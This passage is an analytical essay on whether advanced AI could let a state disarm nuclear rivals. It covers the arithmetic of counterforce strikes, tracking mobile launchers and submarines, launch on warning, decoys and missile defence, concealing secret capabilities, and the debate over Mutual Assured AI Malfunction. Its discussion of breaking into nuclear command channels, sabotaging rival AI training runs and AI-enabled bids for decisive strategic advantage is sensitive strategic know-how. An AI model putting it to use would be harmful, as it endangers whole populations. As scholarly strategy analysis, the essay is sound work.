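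Correlated errors therefore make complete success more likely for a given average accuracy, but they also make failure total. More warheads can make up for independent misses, but they can't raise the chance of success above the chance that the attacker's information is right. The attacker also has no good way to measure that chance, because a successful deception looks just like good intelligence until the missiles land.

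It may not know N either. An intelligence service could estimate N from two independent sources, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second. If satellites find 180 launchers, intercepted messages find 180, and 162 appear in both lists, the estimated total is 180 × 180 / 162, or 200. The method works only if each source has the same chance of finding every launcher. Five launchers that have sat silent in a tunnel for a year would appear on neither list, so they would not change the estimate.

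### How quickly a sighting goes out of date

A launcher that has left its base can be far away by the time a missile arrives. If it travels at speed v for time t, it could be anywhere within a circle of area π(vt)². The table below uses a speed of 60 km/h and assumes for illustration that one warhead destroys any launcher within 3 kilometres. The last column ignores the overlap between explosions, so its figures are minimums.

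| Age of the sighting | Distance the launcher could have travelled | Area to cover | Warheads needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5 km | 79 km² | 3 |
| 10 minutes | 10 km | 314 km² | 11 |
| 30 minutes | 30 km | 2,800 km² | 100 |
| 42 minutes | 42 km | 5,500 km² | 196 |

The last row is based on a 1988 analysis, reported in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015), in which the US Air Force could cut the time needed to retarget ten Minuteman missiles to just under 12 minutes. The missiles would then take about 30 minutes to reach Russia.

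Roads make the search much easier, since a mobile launcher for an intercontinental missile can weigh over 100 tonnes, which limits where it can drive. If analysts know where on a road it was 30 minutes ago, and the road has no junctions, it must be within a stretch 60 kilometres long. Ten warheads could cover that stretch. Covering 200 launchers this way would still take 2,000 warheads, or about 400 if the sightings were five minutes old. Junctions, tunnels and forests would raise these numbers.

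The attacker could avoid the problem by continuously tracking the launcher and steering the missile towards it in flight. But American nuclear missiles generally don't accept outside guidance, because an enemy could corrupt a weapon that receives signals. Press recalls an expert who wished that America's enemies would let their weapons take such updates, since "we'd be in there in a minute". Bombers and armed drones can search for a target and then attack it, but they have to survive over enemy territory.

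During the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft usually couldn't reach Iraq's mobile missile launchers in time, even when crews knew where a launcher had been moments earlier. Iraq fired 88 Scud missiles from these launchers. According to the Atlantic Council, coalition forces saw 42 of the launches but got aircraft within weapons range in only eight cases, with no confirmed kills.

Lieber and Press think modern sensors have improved the odds of finding mobile missile launchers. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) describes their model, in which satellites pass over the roads every 24 minutes, and drones and other aircraft help track launchers between passes. A launcher could travel 24 kilometres in that time, which would leave a circle of about 1,800 square kilometres to search. The model therefore depends heavily on the aircraft, which Russia and China would try to shoot down.

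### How well the Americans tracked Soviet missiles

Long and Green give the best historical evidence that weapons are easier to find than most experts suppose. In the 1950s, many analysts at the RAND Corporation, which did much of the early thinking about nuclear war, assumed that the United States could not locate Soviet bomber bases. But American intelligence had interviewed more than 300,000 people returning from the Soviet Union, and had used German wartime photographs, spy planes and later satellites. One of the few RAND analysts who knew about this secret evidence concluded in 1960 that the Soviet bombers were "sitting ducks".

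Mobile missiles were the next challenge. The Soviet Union deployed the road-mobile SS-25 in 1985, and the same year the White House ordered an urgent programme to find and attack such weapons. American agencies listened for radio traffic. A launcher travelled with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker and guards. The crews had to talk to one another, and the launcher probably reported its position to headquarters occasionally. If analysts learned over several months that a code word meant a particular forest clearing, one intercepted message could give the launcher's exact location.

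How well this worked is still largely secret. Censors have blacked out both pages on the subject in the National Security Agency's official history. But Long and Green found that the goal was to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of the force. Against 200 missiles, that would leave between 50 and 100. Such a strike would have limited the damage to the United States in a war already under way, but it would have been a hopeless way to seek domination. Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked.

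Long and Green also think people draw the wrong lesson from the Scud hunt. Nobody had mapped the Scuds' hiding places before the war, the launch crews used couriers and landlines rather than radio, and a Scud launcher weighed less than half as much as an SS-25. The coalition was also using conventional bombs, which have to land much closer to their target than a nuclear warhead does. These are good reasons to expect better results against nuclear missiles after years of preparation. But a country that knew this history could also stop its crews from using radios. Long and Green reply that this would slow its orders and tie its launchers to fixed meeting points, so hiding this way would weaken its ability to retaliate.

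Since 1991, the United States has acquired stealthy drones, cheap ground sensors that look like rocks, and systems that combine signals from many receivers in real time. AI is best suited to combining signals, because it can learn a unit's habits from years of observations. Stealth has limits. The RQ-170 drone, which Long and Green use as an example, flew undetected over Iran and Pakistan, but one crashed in Iran in 2011.

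### Submarines

Submarines are usually the hardest weapons to find, but the United States was very good at finding Soviet ones for part of the Cold War. Early Soviet submarine missiles had a short range, so the submarines had to enter the Atlantic through the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The US Navy laid a network of underwater microphones that could detect a noisy submarine hundreds of miles away, because sound at a certain depth bends back towards the same layer of water instead of spreading out. The microphones gave only a rough position, so American attack submarines went to the area and followed the Soviet vessel, sometimes for its entire patrol. They followed so closely that there were at least three collisions in 1970.

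The Soviet Union responded in the 1970s with longer-range missiles, which its submarines could fire from protected waters near home. Those waters were too shallow for the effect that carries sound over long distances. The Americans adapted with microphones towed behind ships and sensors that they could lay quickly. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, later said he had felt able to do "something quite serious" to the Soviet missile submarines at very short notice, though nobody tested this. Soviet spies in the US Navy help to explain why the Soviet Union took the threat seriously enough to keep its submarines near home.

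Submarines differ from launchers as targets because only a few are at sea, but each carries many warheads. Suppose a country has four at sea, each with 16 missiles and four warheads per missile. An attacker with a 90 per cent chance of sinking each submarine has a 66 per cent chance of sinking all four. If one escapes, it has 64 warheads. To have a 95 per cent chance of sinking all four, the attacker would need a nearly 99 per cent chance of sinking each one.

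Once a hunter loses contact with a submarine, the area to search grows quickly. A submarine moving quietly at 9 km/h could be anywhere within about 250 square kilometres after an hour. After a day, the area is about 147,000 square kilometres, which is larger than England.

A navy that follows submarines knows when it has lost one, so its government can wait to attack until the navy is following all of them. If the navy holds contact with each of the four 90 per cent of the time, it will be following all four about two-thirds of the time. The attacker's ability to choose its moment is the main reason to take the Cold War record seriously, and it is why silent, undetected submarines are worth so much more to the defender than ones that a pursuer loses now and then.

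Press expects robot submarines, and eventually "quantum sensors", to make submarines easier to find again. Even sceptics think quantum sensors could be fairly mature in about a decade. AI can help to pick out the faint sound of an engine from the noise of the sea. However, seawater absorbs light and most radio waves within a short distance, so a satellite can't photograph a submarine at depth. Modern submarines are also much quieter than the ones the Americans followed in 1970. Navies keep their current detection ranges secret, so public estimates of r for submarines are little more than guesses.

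### Launch on warning and the chain of command

A country that detects a nuclear attack in time can launch its missiles before the attacker's warheads arrive, leaving only empty silos to hit. Strategists call this launch on warning. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* (2026), divides it into steps. Satellites or radar must detect the attack and alert leaders, who then decide what is happening and who is responsible. Their orders must reach the crews, and the missiles must leave their silos. An attacker can prevent the launch by delaying any one of these steps until its warheads arrive.

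Leaders have little time to respond to an attack, even without interference. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. If leaders need 15 minutes to understand the warning and decide, about 15 remain for everything else. A missile from a submarine near the coast can arrive within 10 minutes, before they have decided. Lieber and Press relied on this short flight time in a 2006 scenario for an American attack on Russia. Pimpale describes a plan with 799 targets and 2,890 warheads, which used submarines, bombers and cruise missiles to hit the most urgent targets before the land-based missiles arrived.

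An attacker might also send warheads by an unexpected route. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (2026) examines weapons that enter orbit and come down before completing a circuit, so they could approach the United States from the south. This would delay radar confirmation of the attack. But satellites could still give the first warning, a large radar in Florida faces south, and it is unclear whether these weapons would do much that others can't.

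Pimpale calls this the most mature and least AI-dependent part of a disarming strike. AI could help most in breaking into the computers that carry warnings and orders. According to a source cited by Long and Green, the United States once found a weakness in Soviet communications that would have let it block orders to the missile forces, submarines and bombers. The Soviet Union apparently repaired it later. Such a weakness would be more useful than knowing where any single weapon is, because it could stop every surviving weapon at once. It would also be a single point of failure for the attacker. If the defenders notice an intruder in their nuclear command system, they may raise their alert level and disperse their launchers, which would make the rest of the plan much harder.

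Countries have prepared for the loss of their leaders too. The Soviet Perimeter system could pass the authority to launch to officers in a bunker if Moscow stopped responding. British prime ministers write letters to their submarine commanders, who open them if the government no longer exists. Killing the leadership could give an attacker valuable extra minutes to destroy missiles in their silos, but a submarine captain can take weeks to respond.

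It is hard to know which countries would launch on warning. American policy has long allowed it, but officials have said they would wait for explosions before retaliating. In 2024 Russia announced that it might use nuclear weapons if it received reliable information about a massive attack crossing its border, and Chinese military writers also accept launch on warning. The more a country fears for its silos, the more reason it has to adopt this policy. That is dangerous because warning systems make mistakes. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for American missiles. So if an AI-equipped state let its rivals discover how well it could target them, they could become harder to disarm and more likely to start a war by accident.

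*Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026) considers an unusual response, in which Russia could launch these missiles early in a crisis and keep them flying for tens or perhaps hundreds of hours so that a strike on their bases wouldn't destroy them. But the launches might be visible from space, and an opponent could easily mistake them for the start of an attack.

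### Decoys and missile defence

Decoys defeat a strike by using up the attacker's warheads. The attacker can't risk ignoring any suspected site, so it has to use at least as many warheads on each convincing decoy as on a real target.

The United States came close to building a system on this principle. In the late 1970s the Carter administration planned to move 200 MX missiles secretly among 4,600 shelters. President Reagan cancelled the plan in 1981, so nobody found out whether the Americans could have kept the secret. At two warheads per shelter, the Soviet Union would have needed 9,200 warheads to destroy all 200 missiles. If a spy had learned which shelters held missiles, 400 would have been enough. Informational dominance is most valuable against this kind of defence, because a single secret protects the whole force.

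China may present a similar problem. *China's Nuclear Rise* (Wieninger, 2025) describes three silo fields that satellite images revealed in 2021, each with room for scores of missiles. An attacker could count the silos from the images, but would also have to know which ones held missiles at the time of the attack.

It isn't clear whether AI will help the hider or the finder more. Press thinks it will help the finder more, since machine learning is good at detecting faint patterns in noise, and better programs trained on more data should be harder to fool. He acknowledges a debate and cites Edward Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) on whether AI would work equally well for deception. A hider could use AI to design false radio traffic, plan confusing movements, or test its decoys against a copy of the kind of classifier it expects to face. The hider also has the easier task,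 since it needs to keep only a few weapons hidden. Press adds that even those who doubt AI's abilities here accept that commanders will become less confident that their own forces would survive.

FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes mobile missiles and the systems that hunt them as evolving in response to each other. On that view, a fixed value of r is unrealistic, because the defender has a reason to change its habits when the attacker improves its sensors.

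Missile defence would allow the attacker to miss a few weapons. Suppose each weapon carries one warhead, the first strike destroys it with probability r, and the defence stops it with probability i if it survives. Then

chance that nothing gets through = [1 − (1 − r)(1 − i)]^N

For 200 weapons, with r at 99 per cent and i at 90 per cent, the chance that no weapon gets through is 82 per cent, compared with 13 per cent without the defence. This is the best argument that a disarming strike could become practical, because two fairly good systems together can achieve what would otherwise require a nearly perfect one.

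Existing defences are far from that standard. According to Pimpale, the American system has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. Firing four at each incoming warhead would raise the chance of stopping it to 96 per cent, but the system would run out of interceptors after 11 warheads. If two missiles survived the first strike and each carried four warheads, the system would have about a 72 per cent chance of stopping all eight, assuming there were no decoys. Above the atmosphere there is no air to slow a light balloon, so it follows the same path as a heavy warhead. With five convincing balloons for each warhead, the system would face 48 targets instead of eight.

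An attacker could avoid the decoys by hitting a missile while its engines are still burning, before it releases anything. That leaves only a few minutes, which is why designers want interceptors in orbit. But satellites in low orbit circle the Earth, so only a small fraction of them are near the right launch site at any moment. Pimpale suggests a constellation of about 100,000, which he thinks AI could make cheap enough for a superpower. *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026) gives a much less favorable assessment of a proposal called Brilliant Swarms. Its satellites would be too small to stop missiles while their engines were burning, so they would have to attack later, after the decoys were released. The paper adds that any country able to build a long-range missile and a warhead for it, including North Korea, could build effective countermeasures.

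### Whether retaliation has to be certain

The Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang modelled a Soviet attack on China in 1984 and American attacks in 2000 and 2010 in *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), and found that China's ability to retaliate was "far from assured" in all of them. His results support Lieber and Press's claim that an arsenal can be vulnerable. But China accepted this vulnerability for decades, and nobody attacked it. Wu concludes that China's standard for effective deterrence is very low. In his view, China only has to keep an attacker from being confident of success.

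A strike with a 95 per cent chance of destroying every weapon still carries a one-in-twenty risk of nuclear retaliation, which a leader may or may not accept. Wu doesn't claim that any doubt about a strike's success is enough to deter it. In *Certainty of Uncertainty* he points to 1969, when the Soviet Union made nuclear threats against China during a border conflict. China already had nuclear weapons, but too few to prevent the threats. He thinks the two superpowers began to credit China with some ability to retaliate only after it deployed a new missile in the mid-1970s.

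China is also harder to disarm than it was in Wu's models. According to Pentagon estimates cited by Pimpale, its arsenal grew from the low 200s in 2020 to about 600 warheads in 2025, and could reach 1,000 by 2030. If the 600 were separate targets and an attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, its chance of destroying them all would be about 0.2 per cent. One target may hold several warheads, which would help the attacker. In a 2019 talk, Wu called it highly unlikely that the United States could push China's deterrent back below its 2010 level, given China's economic and technical strength.

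### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Mostly nuclear specialists studied this subject until people who expected very powerful AI took it up. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) asked whether artificial general intelligence would end the deterrence that had kept the superpowers from total war. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani wrote about the same question in *Foreign Affairs* and discussed it on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026. The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, summarized them as saying that if AI undermined deterrence, it could make a state "unrivalled in its capabilities to threaten, coerce and dominate its adversaries". They consider it an open question whether AI will undermine deterrence.

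*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats the same possibility as a reason to avoid a race. It argues that drones and other autonomous weapons could destroy command posts and missiles very quickly, that AI could locate warheads and submarines, and that using AI in military decisions could make a major war more likely. Even if AI never made it possible to locate submarines, a government that believed its rival could find its submarines might put its forces on higher alert or act first in a crisis.

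The main disagreement is over which side could adapt faster. Pimpale imagines a conflict in the mid-2030s between the United States and China in which one side has much better AI. He estimates that the leader could be ready for a disarming strike two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead, because it could respond to each countermeasure faster than its rival could invent the next. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) supports part of this argument. Work on the first of America's new Columbia-class submarines formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class will serve until late in the century. If AI greatly sped up science, an opponent might find a way to defeat such a submarine before the navy could change the design.

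That comparison exaggerates the defender's difficulty, because some countermeasures take less than eleven years. A country can send more of its existing submarines to sea or move its launchers out of their garrisons. It can also dig tunnels and build decoys, which Pimpale himself says could be done relatively quickly. The attacker has to build and launch an enormous number of satellites, and its rivals would see them go up. It might disguise them, as Pimpale suggests for orbiting nuclear weapons hidden inside a supposed space data centre, but one spy could expose the plan.

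Pimpale's most plausible version is a surprise attack in peacetime, when Russian and Chinese mobile launchers are normally in their garrisons and many submarines are in port. The attacker would then need to find only the few submarines at sea. Much of the tracking technology would be unnecessary, but the plan would depend on secrecy. If the victim had even a few days' warning and dispersed its forces, the attacker would again have the problem of sightings going out of date and search areas growing.

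*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) notes that states have always had to work to maintain mutual vulnerability. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences so that each would remain exposed to the other. The paper predicts that states will protect themselves from a rival's AI in a comparable way, by spying on its projects and sabotaging the most threatening ones. If this prediction is right, a state that is a few years from being able to carry out a disarming strike might never gain that ability.

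### What a superintelligence could change

A superintelligence would have more ways to raise r than a collection of narrow tools would. It could design better sensors, notice connections between sources that no analyst had thought to compare, and look for flaws in every computer that handles a launch order. It might also make interceptors much cheaper. If it cut the misses in the original example tenfold, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, the chance that none of the 200 weapons would be left would rise from 13 to 82 per cent. A further tenfold cut would raise it to 98 per cent.

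Some obstacles would remain even if a superintelligence designed the attack. Ballistic missiles follow the laws of motion, so an intercontinental flight would still take about half an hour. A faster weapon, such as a laser, would need a clear line of sight and a great deal of power. Seawater would still absorb radio waves. A superintelligence might extract far more from existing data than people expect, but not the position of a launcher that no sensor had recorded. It would also need time to build its satellites and missiles, and its rivals could react in the meantime.

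The attacker also couldn't run a full trial against the real arsenal before attacking. It could practise only in simulations, which would share its assumptions about the enemy. It could test those assumptions with more spying, and probe one part of the command system at a time, at some risk of discovery.

AI might make the greatest difference by controlling the weapons instead of destroying them. A system that could break into all the channels that carry launch orders, or persuade the officers who use them, wouldn't need to locate each submarine or find 200 separate targets. But nuclear forces use several independent channels, some of them old and simple, and their crews have instructions for a total loss of communication. If a submarine captain hears nothing, he may eventually conclude that his country has been destroyed and open the letter of instructions in his safe.

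## Turning a secret advantage into control over rivals

A state that thinks it has found all its rivals' weapons must decide whether to trust its intelligence, and then how to use it. It could strike, but Turchin would prefer that it make its rivals capitulate and accept inspections without a fight. Either way, the state risks a great deal by relying on secrets that it tends to reveal when it uses them.

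### Knowing that the advantage is real

A government can't test its missiles and software against a weapon it has never heard of, so it may not know whether it has a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). According to *Narrow AI Nanny*, two sides that can't tell who is ahead may both refrain from attacking. This uncertainty could therefore keep the peace even when one side is much stronger.

Turchin thinks informational dominance is an exception because the advantage would come with evidence that it was sufficient. A state that can read all its enemy's files can look up how strong the enemy is, whereas a state that builds a better missile learns nothing about the enemy's missiles. His example is the Allied code-breakers' confidence that they were ahead, but the Battle of the Atlantic showed that this confidence was unreliable.

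A spy deceived by the enemy can feel as certain as one who has succeeded. During the Second World War, British intelligence caught nearly all the German agents in Britain and had many of them send home false reports, which the Germans trusted for years. They gave an Iron Cross to one double agent, Juan Pujol, who had helped persuade them that the Normandy landings were a diversion.

The absence of suspicious signs may do little to show that a state's access to a rival's files is genuine. If the state is 90 per cent sure that it is, the odds are 9 to 1. The state then watches for another year and notices nothing wrong. If a skilled deceiver would have been just as likely to produce a quiet year, the odds are still 9 to 1. To become 99 per cent sure, the state needs evidence that is 11 times as likely if the access is genuine as if it is a trick.

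Such evidence can exist, because a deceiver is reluctant to give away anything really valuable. If the files led the state to a rival's best spies, for example, the files would probably be genuine. But the state would have to arrest the spies to make sure, and the rival would wonder how the state had found them.

A government may know little about its own strength. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes how the United States protects its most secret weapons by telling very few people about them. Officials who know about all the Pentagon's secret programmes may not know about those of the intelligence agencies. In war games, players who lack clearance have to trust that a secret weapon exists and will work, and one participant called such weapons "magic pixie dust". *Article Review 145* (Holmes, 2020) adds that a weapon may work less well than its owner expects if nobody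 has practised with it under realistic conditions. A leader deciding whether to gamble on a secret AI system might never have seen it used and might have only a few people to ask about it.

### How sure a state would have to be

The confidence a state needs depends on what it would gain and lose. Let p be the chance that its move succeeds, V the gain if it does and C the loss if it doesn't, all measured against leaving things as they are. Acting is worthwhile on average if

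pV − (1 − p)C > 0

which rearranges to

p > C / (V + C)

If failure would be 99 times as bad as success would be good, a strike is worth attempting only if its chance of success exceeds 99 per cent. A government that expects to lose dozens of cities in a failed strike might well see the stakes that way.

The probability p covers every part of the plan. If the weapons have a 99.5 per cent chance of working when the intelligence is right, the state also has to be about 99.5 per cent sure of its intelligence for p to reach 99 per cent.

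The formula assumes that waiting is harmless, which may not be true in a race. If waiting carries an expected loss of L, perhaps because a rival is close to a DSA of its own, the threshold falls to (C − L) / (V + C).

| Loss from failure, compared with the gain from success | Chance of success needed if waiting is harmless | Chance needed if waiting would cost half as much as failure |
|---|---|---|
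| Equal | 50% | 25% |
| 9 times as large | 90% | 45% |
| 99 times as large | 99% | 49.5% |

A frightened government could therefore rationally attack with roughly even odds of success, even though it would never have accepted those odds just to dominate the world. The calculation depends on its leaders' estimates of V, C and L, which nobody can measure. For example, a dictator who cares little about his own cities has a low C, and a leader who exaggerates the threat from abroad has a high L.

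Threatening a rival requires less confidence than attacking it, as long as a failed threat doesn't lead to war. If the rival merely refuses and closes the leak, the state loses an intelligence source. If that loss is a quarter as large as the gain from success, a 20 per cent chance of success is enough to justify the threat. This is the best reason to take Turchin's "almost peaceful" takeover seriously, since a state far too unsure to attack might still try a threat. It would then have to convince its rival that the threat was real.

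### Revealing or concealing

In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale divides the routes to a DSA into public and covert capabilities. A public capability, such as a nuclear arsenal, still works when everyone knows about it, so its owner can threaten to use it and may never have to. A covert capability, such as a drone swarm that an AI company has hidden from the government, loses its value once others find out about it. He concludes that covert capabilities tend to do more harm, because their owners can benefit from them only by using them.

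Green and Long use the term "clandestine capabilities" for military advantages that a rival could counter if it knew about them. A new tank doesn't qualify, because it still works if the enemy has read about it. One of their examples is a flaw in the electronics of North Korean missiles, which press reports have alleged the United States can exploit to disrupt the missiles before launch. North Korea could repair the flaw as soon as it learned of it. American leaders kept quiet about tracking Soviet submarines for the same reason. After Soviet spies found out, the Americans needed years to recover part of what they had lost.

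A clandestine capability deters nobody while its owner keeps it secret. If the owner announces it without proof, the rival will probably think the owner is bluffing. Proving the claim risks losing the capability. Holmes quotes Henry Kissinger's description of deterrence as the product of capability, will and the opponent's belief in both. Because the factors multiply, even an overwhelming capability doesn't deter an opponent who doesn't believe in it.

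Britain faced this choice in 1927, when its code-breakers were reading Soviet diplomatic telegrams. To justify breaking off relations with Moscow, Prime Minister Stanley Baldwin read some of the telegrams aloud in the House of Commons. Soviet diplomats then switched to one-time pads, which are unbreakable when used correctly, and Britain lost nearly all access to their messages for years.

Green and Long suggest that a government deciding whether to reveal a secret capability should ask whether it could achieve the same effect in other ways and how easily the adversary could respond. In 1983 the Reagan administration published intercepted Soviet radio messages to show that Moscow was lying about shooting down a Korean airliner. The intercepts were useful but replaceable, and the Soviet air defence forces were too bureaucratic to change their communications quickly. The Americans told nobody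 about CANOPY WING, an alleged method of interfering with Soviet military orders, because nothing could replace it and the Soviets could have repaired the weakness fairly easily. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long (2020) similarly conclude that, in peacetime competition, states are more likely to signal a secret capability if they could duplicate it and if the adversary might struggle to counter it.

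By both tests, a state with Turchin's informational dominance should conceal it. A state that could read everything its rival wrote would have no substitute for that access, and the rival could end much of it by changing its codes and disconnecting its networks. Yet Turchin admits that a "credible demonstration of the disarming capability" may be necessary to make the rival comply. The more the state relies on information rather than force, the more of its advantage it would lose through such a demonstration.

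A state with a secret advantage might show rivals what it can do but hide how, as the United States did with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. The Soviets learned that stealth worked, while American intelligence apparently fed them misleading details about how it worked. In 1988 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) still had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth aircraft. A state with informational dominance could similarly send a foreign president a transcript of his last cabinet meeting without revealing whether the source was a microphone, a broken cipher or one of his ministers.

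The comparison with stealth is imperfect because countering a stealth aircraft requires new radar, which takes years to develop, whereas the president can send his submarines to sea and his missile launchers into the forests without knowing how the transcript got out. An ultimatum also has to give him time to consult his generals and decide, and they can disperse the weapons in that time. If the attacker's plan relied on a single flaw shared by all the rival's computers, demonstrating it on one of them could lead the rival to repair them all.

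Hinting at a capability might be safer than demonstrating it. Mahnken notes in *Selective Disclosure* that a state can reveal something about a new system to make its competitors spend money on countermeasures before they properly understand it. But a state with no special access can give the same hints, so a sensible rival will discount them.

Even a rival that fully believed the threat would give in only if it expected better treatment afterwards than it would get by resisting. A government that accepts foreign inspectors and hands over its weapons can no longer enforce the other side's promises, and the stronger the state making the demand, the less its rival can rely on them. Turchin's state would have to offer terms that its rival could trust, and code-breaking would not help it do that.

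### The American atomic monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from the summer of 1945 until the Soviet test of 29 August 1949. It also had the world's largest economy and had just used the bombs on two cities. No state since the Second World War has been better placed to turn a technological lead into control over its rivals.

The American nuclear lead was smaller than it looked. According to figures the government later declassified, the United States had nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947, 50 in mid-1948 and about 170 in 1949. In 1948 a team of 39 people needed more than two days to assemble one, and only about 30 aircraft could carry them. The government kept the size of the stockpile so secret that President Truman was shocked in April 1947, when the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission told him how few bombs there were and that none was ready for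 use.

In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned attack with 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities could kill as many as 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. But the committee didn't expect this to make the Soviet Union surrender, or to stop its army from advancing quickly into Western Europe. The Soviet Union had won the war against Germany despite losing about 27 million people.

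The Americans did try to use their position to shape the future of atomic energy. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or control every dangerous part of the atomic industry, starting with the uranium mines, and would send inspectors into every country. No member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect an offender. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. At the end of the year the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it was never put into effect.

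Baruch's demand for inspections was close to the one Turchin wants a dominant state to make, and the Soviets had reasons to reject it. They would have had to open their country to foreigners and give up their own bomb programme while the Americans still had bombs, under an authority in which the United States and its friends had most of the votes. The plan also came without an ultimatum. The philosopher Bertrand Russell thought it needed one and suggested that the West threaten the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) use Russell's proposal to show that a dangerous new weapon can lead even people who normally oppose war to propose threatening it.

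General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in early 1946 that a truly realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. This closely matches Pimpale's operational test for a DSA. Pimpale reports that several senior officers favoured a preventive war during the early Cold War, but the idea never got beyond a strategy exercise. He quotes Dwight Eisenhower's objection that "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." Eisenhower became president in 1953, after the monopoly had ended.

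Historians disagree mainly about how much of American restraint came from weakness and how much from unwillingness. The shortage of bombs and the Harmon estimate are evidence of weakness. There is also evidence of unwillingness: Truman halted the atomic bombing after Nagasaki because he couldn't bear to kill another hundred thousand people, and Americans in 1946 wanted their soldiers home. A third view is that the United States had little to gain from conquest because it was already getting much of what it wanted in Western Europe and Japan.

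Weakness is probably enough to explain American restraint in 1946 and 1947, but it explains less of it in later years. By 1953 the United States had more than a thousand bombs, perhaps ten times as many as the Soviet Union, and its leaders still rejected preventive war. The Soviets could by then retaliate, at least against Western Europe, so scruples alone might not have stopped the Americans. The case suggests that a government can decline to use a very large military lead for a mixture of reasons, any one of which might apply to a government with powerful AI.

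The atomic monopoly didn't give the Americans their way even in lesser disputes. In June 1948 the Soviets blocked the roads and railways to West Berlin. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but those particular aircraft couldn't carry atomic bombs, and the Soviets kept the blockade going until May 1949. A huge airlift ended it. The Soviets never shot at the transport planes, perhaps partly because they feared the bomb.

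In Bostrom's sense, the United States probably didn't have a DSA, because its bombs weren't enough to dominate the Soviet Union, let alone the world. It didn't pass Pimpale's test either. To stop the Soviet programme, American planners would have had to know where it was and how far it had got. But on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test, the CIA still thought the first Soviet bomb would most probably come in mid-1953.

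Turchin's state would be in nearly the opposite position, with excellent information about its rivals but not much more force than they had. Better intelligence would have helped Groves more than another fifty bombs, so the failure of 1945 to 1949 doesn't show that informational dominance would fail too. But the Americans could show their weapon to the world without weakening it, and they still couldn't get the Soviet Union to accept inspectors. A state that would lose its advantage by revealing it would find it harder to get rivals to accept them.

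### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues apply a version of Groves's idea to every state. They expect rivals to sabotage any state's bid for sole control of superintelligence before it succeeds. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. Because every government can foresee the sabotage, none should think the bid worth making.

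The sabotage could escalate in stages. A state might start by secretly corrupting a rival's training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on its data centres, then bomb them, and finally threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to tell one another about these stages in advance, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections, so that a first act of sabotage doesn't turn into a general war.

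*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that the threat is practical because the most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of chips, in buildings so large and hot that they are difficult to put underground. Most laboratories are also poorly protected against foreign spies, and powerful states could hold up the supply of new chips for months or years. The paper stresses that MAIM, unlike mutual assured destruction, is a threat to act first rather than to retaliate after an attack, and compares it to American efforts to stop Iran from developing a bomb. Sabotage can serve this purpose even if the victim can't tell who did it.

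Critics have focused on when a state should act. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves a little at a time and no single improvement seems worth a war. Hendrycks has proposed drawing the line at thousands of AIs doing AI research with no human involvement. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replies that this might be too late, because AIs that write legitimate software could soon afterwards be writing a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal.

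Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years between automated research and superintelligence, and that deterrence can work without exact limits. For example, nobody has used a cyberattack to bring down the American power grid, even though the United States has never said exactly how it would respond. This is a fair point about threats in general, but everyone would notice a blackout. AI was already writing much of the code at American laboratories by 2026, and it would be hard to say when a foreign government should have objected.

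A state also has to find out what its rivals are doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress because a better algorithm can matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a model developed with far less infrastructure than its American competitors used. Conversely, if China stockpiled chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service, the United States might wrongly conclude that it was racing for superintelligence.

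High stakes make such false alarms more likely to cause an attack. Let q be the chance that a suspicious project is really dangerous, s the chance that sabotage would stop it, D the damage the project would otherwise do and K the expected damage from retaliation. Sabotage reduces expected damage if q × s × D is greater than K. If D is 100, K is 5 and sabotage works half the time, q only has to exceed 10 per cent. A state that attacked projects when q was just above that level would hit harmless ones about nine times in ten.

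MIRI doubts that sabotage would achieve much. Developers can restore a damaged model from a saved copy, and even Stuxnet is thought to have affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games the essay reports, the United States and China sabotaged each other constantly, and both kept going but more slowly. However, a delay can be enough to erase a lead. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025, so a six-month delay to the American effort would have drawn the two level, though sabotage by both sides would tend to cancel out.

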